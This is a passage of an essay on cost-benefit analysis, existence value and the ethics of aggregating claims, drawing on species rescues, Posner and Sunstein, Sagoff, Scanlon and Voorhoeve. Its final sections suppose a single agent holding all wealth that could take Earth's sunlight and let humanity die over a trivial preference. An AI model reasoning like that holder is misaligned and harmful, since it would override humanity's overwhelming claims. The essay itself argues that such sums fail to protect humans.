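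Mao changed his mind in March 1960, after insects had spread and scientists had again sent him evidence, and bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list of pests. The government reportedly then imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though a formal record of the purchase is hard to find. This correction was possible because sparrows turned out to be useful and other countries still had them. Someone who held every member of a useless species and wiped it out would have no reason to regret it and no remaining population to restore it from.

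### The rescues people remember

The ibex and the deer show that one person's minor interest can be enough to save a species, but not how often it is. Suppose 100 rulers each controlled the last herd of a different species, and only five cared enough to protect it. Later generations would find five surviving species, each with a story about the ruler who saved it. If 95 had cared, they would find 95 such stories. Every surviving species would have had a protector either way, so we could only tell the two cases apart by counting the herds that died out.

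Species that died out because nobody kept them are hard to count. The wild Père David's deer of Hainan disappeared at some unknown time after 1868, and for about 150 years nearly everyone overlooked the two skins that proved they had existed. If none had been kept in Beijing or Woburn, hardly anyone would know of the species.

The same selection makes single owners look better than crowds. A species ends up with one owner only after people have killed it off everywhere else, so these stories always compare a king with hunters who failed to hold back. Species that many people protected together never got down to one herd that a king had to save. The hunters also weren't a fair test of a large group, because they had no working way to make one another stop, and each left the restraint to others, as donors may do with a collection box.

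Ibex, milu and bison, which survived, are also all large animals that look splendid as trophies or in a park, and rulers have long liked to hunt such animals. Records of royal hunts are therefore no guide to what a king would have done for a species he had no interest in hunting, such as a snail.

Motive is a further problem, because nearly all of these protectors got something for their money. Victor Emmanuel II paid for guards and got hunting in return, so he gave up less than someone who merely liked the idea of ibex would have. His grandson is a better test because he had largely lost interest in hunting. He did have the species in mind when he offered his reserve for a national park, but it was easy to give away a reserve he no longer wanted and could hardly afford. Nobody knows whether he would have kept paying the guards for the ibex's sake if no one had been willing to take over.

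None of these rulers controlled the whole world, so a species could survive after its protector lost interest or power, which it could not do under a true single holder. The ibex had Swiss buyers and the Italian state, and the deer and the bison had foreign zoos. Officials and scientists could argue with Mao, though he took two years to listen.

Some of these motives depended on other people. An emperor keeps rare deer as a sign of rank because others will recognise it, and a king hangs horns in his castle partly for his guests. The Italian kings refused to sell their ibex because they wanted to own what others couldn't have. An agent that already had everything might still like ibex, but it could not want them for prestige.

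## Whose interests the sum counts

The ibex survived because the king's guards protected them, but whether they were worth protecting is a separate question that doesn't depend on the king's taste for hunting. The economist's justification, that people valued a species at more than it cost to save, assumes that those people benefit from its existence. It also lets many tiny benefits outweigh one person's large loss, and it leaves out anyone who can't pay.

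### Beliefs and benefits

American agencies have to list the costs and benefits of major regulations before they issue them. Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the list should include people's moral commitments. They compare two imaginary shoppers. Jane has a seafood intolerance, and a law on allergen labels saves her the $1,000 a year she used to spend at specialist shops. Sam can eat anything but cares about dolphins. He gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects them, and he is delighted when Congress sets rules for labelling tuna as dolphin-safe.

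Jane is plainly better off. Posner and Sunstein argue that Sam is too, because he suffers when he hears about dolphins caught in nets. They consider his willingness to pay the best available measure of that suffering. An agency that ignores him treats his concern as worthless and will regulate too weakly. They think ignoring him may also be unlawful. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down a rule for assessing environmental damage because it ignored what people would pay for the continued existence of wild places and animals.

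The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks this kind of reasoning confuses a belief with a benefit. In an essay printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Community Based Environmental Decision Making* (2000), he describes teaching a seminar at Gettysburg College, near the Civil War battlefield. To provoke the students, he told them that the National Park Service should auction the battlefield to the highest bidder, perhaps Disney. One student objected that the Park Service ought to honour the dead. Sagoff gave her the economist's answer, that a survey could be used to find out what she would pay for that, and the amount could be counted as her benefit. She replied that she had said what she thought the country should do and nothing about her own well-being.

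Environmental economists generally define economic value as a change in someone's welfare. But a person can offer to help pay to save a butterfly because they believe society should save it, without expecting to gain anything. If every American would give a dime, the offers would add up to more than $30 million. For Sagoff, that figure is only the amount of money people would put behind an opinion. Sagoff (1998), in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods*, treats such judgements as principled views about the public interest, which citizens and legislators should argue about as they would about a war.

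Some evidence suggests that survey respondents think this way. Sagoff cites D. A. Schkade and J. W. Payne, who found that ethical considerations came up often and significantly affected the amounts people offered. Krutilla had tied existence value to welfare by writing of the "acute distress" that nature lovers feel when a species is lost. Sagoff answers that getting the outcome you prefer doesn't guarantee you will feel any better.

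The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Posner and Sunstein would exclude someone who pays purely on principle and would feel no loss if the dolphins died, though they suspect such people are unusual. If a million people would each pay $10, the $1 million rescue passes the test as long as more than a tenth of that money reflects a benefit to the people paying. Ordinary surveys can't establish this, because they ask for an amount and people may have several reasons for it. Sagoff thinks economists who want to measure benefits should ask what people would pay for the improvement in their own welfare alone, but I doubt many people could say.

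Counting moral commitments also includes some that most economists would rather exclude. Some people would pay to ban same-sex marriage or to close shops on Sundays. Posner and Sunstein would have agencies ignore any commitment that conflicts with the Constitution or a statute, and they accept that a government might also refuse to count outsiders' objections to private conduct. These limits are sensible, but they come from law and political philosophy, so the sum depends on an earlier decision about whose feelings to count.

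Sagoff seems right about what the totals mean. Carson replies that leaving existence value out amounts to setting it at zero, but this matters only where the calculation decides the outcome. An agency can leave existence value out and still protect a species because the Endangered Species Act requires protection.

### A logger and a hundred million households

Even if existence value is a real benefit, adding it up can produce a disturbing result. Suppose protecting an owl gives each of 100 million households a dollar's worth of satisfaction and puts 1,000 loggers out of work. Each logger would need $80,000 to be as well off as before. The gains come to $100 million and the losses to $80 million, so protection passes the test, even though a logger could lose a house for the sake of a benefit that each household would hardly miss.

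This is less troubling if the loggers get the money. A tax of 80 cents per household would pay each of them $80,000, and nobody would end up worse off. But the test requires only that the gains exceed the losses, not that anyone pay the loggers.

The government took federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off the market to protect the spotted owl and other threatened species. According to the National Academies' *Economic Methods of Valuation*, that forest had supplied about 10 per cent of the nation's softwood lumber. A cut that large raises the price of timber, which gives producers in other regions a reason to sell more. Those extra sales reduce the loss to the country but don't help loggers in Oregon.

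### Jones and the World Cup

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon invented a case in 1998 that isolates the problem. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

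With 100 million viewers, the interruption takes away 25 million hours of football, or about 2,850 years. Under Scanlon's contractualism, the viewers cannot pool those hours. An act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one somebody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on behalf of a single individual. The rescuers therefore compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and Jones's is always stronger. For the same reason, a logger's complaint would probably be stronger than that of any household that stands to lose a dollar's worth of satisfaction.

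Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would share Scanlon's judgement about the match. A more serious difficulty with comparing people one at a time is that it also favours saving one person from death over saving 1,000 others from full-body paralysis, a case where most people think the numbers matter.

Some philosophers therefore let claims add up only when they are close enough in strength. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends the best-known version of this view. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and you should help the side whose relevant claims have the greater total. On this view, a thousand paralyses can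 outweigh a death, but no number of disappointed viewers can outweigh Jones's claim. Similarly, Mann (2026) writes that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death.

Voorhoeve gives his reason in the title of a later article, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). It is easy to sympathise with a person who wants help to avoid paralysis even though a stranger will die, but hard to sympathise with one who makes the same demand to avoid a headache.

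On this view, the dollar's worth of satisfaction probably doesn't count against a logger's livelihood at all. But suppose the $100 million came from 10,000 people who would each pay $10,000, perhaps because they had spent years studying the owls. Their claims might be strong enough to count. The total is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a survey average whether protecting the owl is fair to the loggers.

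The main problem with limited aggregation is that it can produce cyclic rankings. *How to Count Sore Throats*, by Bourguignon and Mossé, gives an example in which one death counts as much as ten severe illnesses, ten severe illnesses count as much as 1,000 mild ones, and mild illnesses never count against a death. Eleven severe illnesses then outweigh one death, and 2,000 mild illnesses outweigh the eleven severe ones, but the death outweighs the 2,000 mild illnesses. If someone can help only one of the three groups, each choice is outweighed by another. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems this creates.

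Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, criticises the internal logic of limited aggregation. In a choice between saving one dying person and curing 1,001 people with mild illnesses, the view favours the dying person. Now add ten severely ill people to each side. On some versions of the view, the ten who joined the mildly ill balance the death, and the 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the other ten severe ones. The view then oddly favours the mildly ill side, although the additions to each side were equal. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's charge of inconsistency.

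Bourguignon and Mossé object that this reversal is unfair. In the philosopher Frances Kamm's case, you can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. Many people think you should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé explain that a toss gives each person a 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. In the reversal, everything balances except one mild illness, so choosing on the basis of that illness would deny the dying person the same chance. Anyone who would toss the coin in Kamm's case should therefore reject the reversal.

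Full aggregation avoids these puzzles by counting every claim in every comparison. If 2,000 mild illnesses outweigh eleven severe ones, and those outweigh a death, then the mild illnesses outweigh the death. Defenders of full aggregation can also point out that people accept small risks for small comforts. If ten million people drive to a shop for headache pills, each with a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash, about one will die, yet hardly anyone thinks they should have stayed at home. But each driver takes the risk for their own headache, whereas Jones and the loggers bear losses for the comfort of others.

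Under full aggregation, Jones may have to wait to be rescued. To justify rescuing him at once, an hour of shocks would have to be more than 25 million times as bad as missing an hour of football, and a larger audience could still outweigh his pain. Giving extra weight to the worst off only raises the number of viewers required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many people who judge acts by the rules with the best results would say that those rules require rescuing Jones, so his case doesn't count against their view. Where the best rules do favour the many, Parfit would let people object to a principle because it leaves everyone together worse off. Philosophers who became contractualists to protect people like Jones may think this gives up their reason for doing so.

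### Who has standing

Each of these theories needs a list of whose claims to consider, and economists call a place on that list standing. Loomis cites a 1986 article by Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae, who called the choice of whom to include crucial but rarely addressed. Loomis was asking about residents of other states, who have money. A person with standing but no money can still count for nothing, because the sum measures interests by what people would pay.

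Critics have long objected that adding up willingness to pay gives richer people more weight. Posner and Sunstein reply that poor people spend less on safety because they need the money for other things, such as their children's school supplies, and that making them buy more safety than they want doesn't help them. That is a good answer when people pay for their own protection, but not when somebody else would pay. Regulators already depart from willingness to pay by using a single figure of about $9 million for each life saved, whether the person is rich or poor.

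A person with no money could offer only $0 to stay alive, but would probably not accept any amount of money to die. Which valuation belongs in the sum depends on whether the person already had a right to live, which a survey cannot settle.

A snow leopard has no money and is not on the list. Posner and Sunstein illustrate the problem with an imaginary 100,000 dolphins. If Sam's $1,000 donation were the measure of their value, each dolphin would be worth one cent. With 1,000 people like Sam, each would be worth $10, and if the Sams all disappeared, the dolphins would be worth nothing, though they would not have changed. Posner and Sunstein agree with the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham that animals' well-being matters in its own right. If people wiped out the dolphins, they would harm Sam and also do a wrong that has nothing to do with him, and willingness to pay measures only the harm to Sam.

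Existence value can leave out an animal's interests even when people care a great deal about the species. When one leopard dies and another is born, the species survives, so someone who values its existence has lost nothing, even though the first leopard has lost its life.

A moral theory also needs to specify whose interests count. Contractualism seems to leave out animals and future people, because it tests a principle by whether individuals could reasonably reject it. Voorhoeve's rule gives a claim to any individual whose well-being is at stake. That seems to include a leopard, though its claim would be difficult to compare with a logger's.

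### One agent's wish

If one agent holds all the wealth, nobody else can pay, so the sum has only one term and the benefits exceed the costs exactly when that agent prefers the result. Anything the agent wants to do therefore passes the test. For example, if an agent with $100 billion would pay $44 to keep humanity and values Earth's sunlight at $45, taking the sunlight has a net benefit of $1.

Humanity is in the dolphins' position here, and the holder is in Sam's. Even the holder's preference might not belong in the sum. Posner and Sunstein count a preference only when the person suffers if it goes unmet, and they describe an agent that feels nothing but would still pay to protect dolphins. If the holder were like that, Posner and Sunstein's sum would include no benefit, however much the holder would pay.

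If the sum counts humans directly, and each of 8 billion people has a claim of strength 1 to stay alive, their claims total 8 billion. If they live, the holder loses Earth's sunlight, worth $45 of its $100 billion. Relative to wealth, that is like a person with $100,000 losing less than a hundredth of a cent. Generously assuming this loss is a thousandth as bad for the holder as death is for a human, the holder's claim is 0.001. A preference the holder would pay $10 to satisfy adds about 0.0002, to the humans' side if it wants to keep them or to the other side if it wants to be rid of them.

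| What the holder would pay | What ought to happen if human claims count | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to keep humans | Humans survive | Humans survive |
| $10 to keep humans | Humans survive | Humans die |
| Nothing | Humans survive | Humans die |
| $10 to be rid of humans | Humans survive | Humans die |

The middle column is the same whichever view of the Jones case is right. Theories of aggregation disagree when one person's large loss competes with many people's small gains. Here the humans have both the stronger claims and the greater numbers, so comparing people one at a time, adding up all the claims, and adding only the claims that are close in strength all favour them.

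That could change if the holder had an enormous capacity for well-being. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from every resource that maximising total welfare would mean giving it everything. If we add up all the claims, humans ought to give way only if the holder's loss would be at least as bad as 8 billion deaths. If we compare claims one at a time, a loss twice as bad as one death would be enough, because it would outweigh each human's claim in turn. This second method protects Jones from the crowd, but it would be much worse than adding up claims at protecting a crowd from a utility monster.

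A slight preference may not even be a fair way to choose among humans. Suppose the powerful agent could save only one of two equally large cities and slightly preferred the music of one. If a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives, the agent's taste in music presumably shouldn't decide which city survives, and the agent ought to toss a coin.

None of this would stop the holder from doing as it liked. The loggers could sue, vote or shame their neighbours into paying them, but humans who owned nothing could only tell the holder what they wanted. Christiano points out that kind people change course when those they are helping object, but this applies only to a holder that already cares what humans want.
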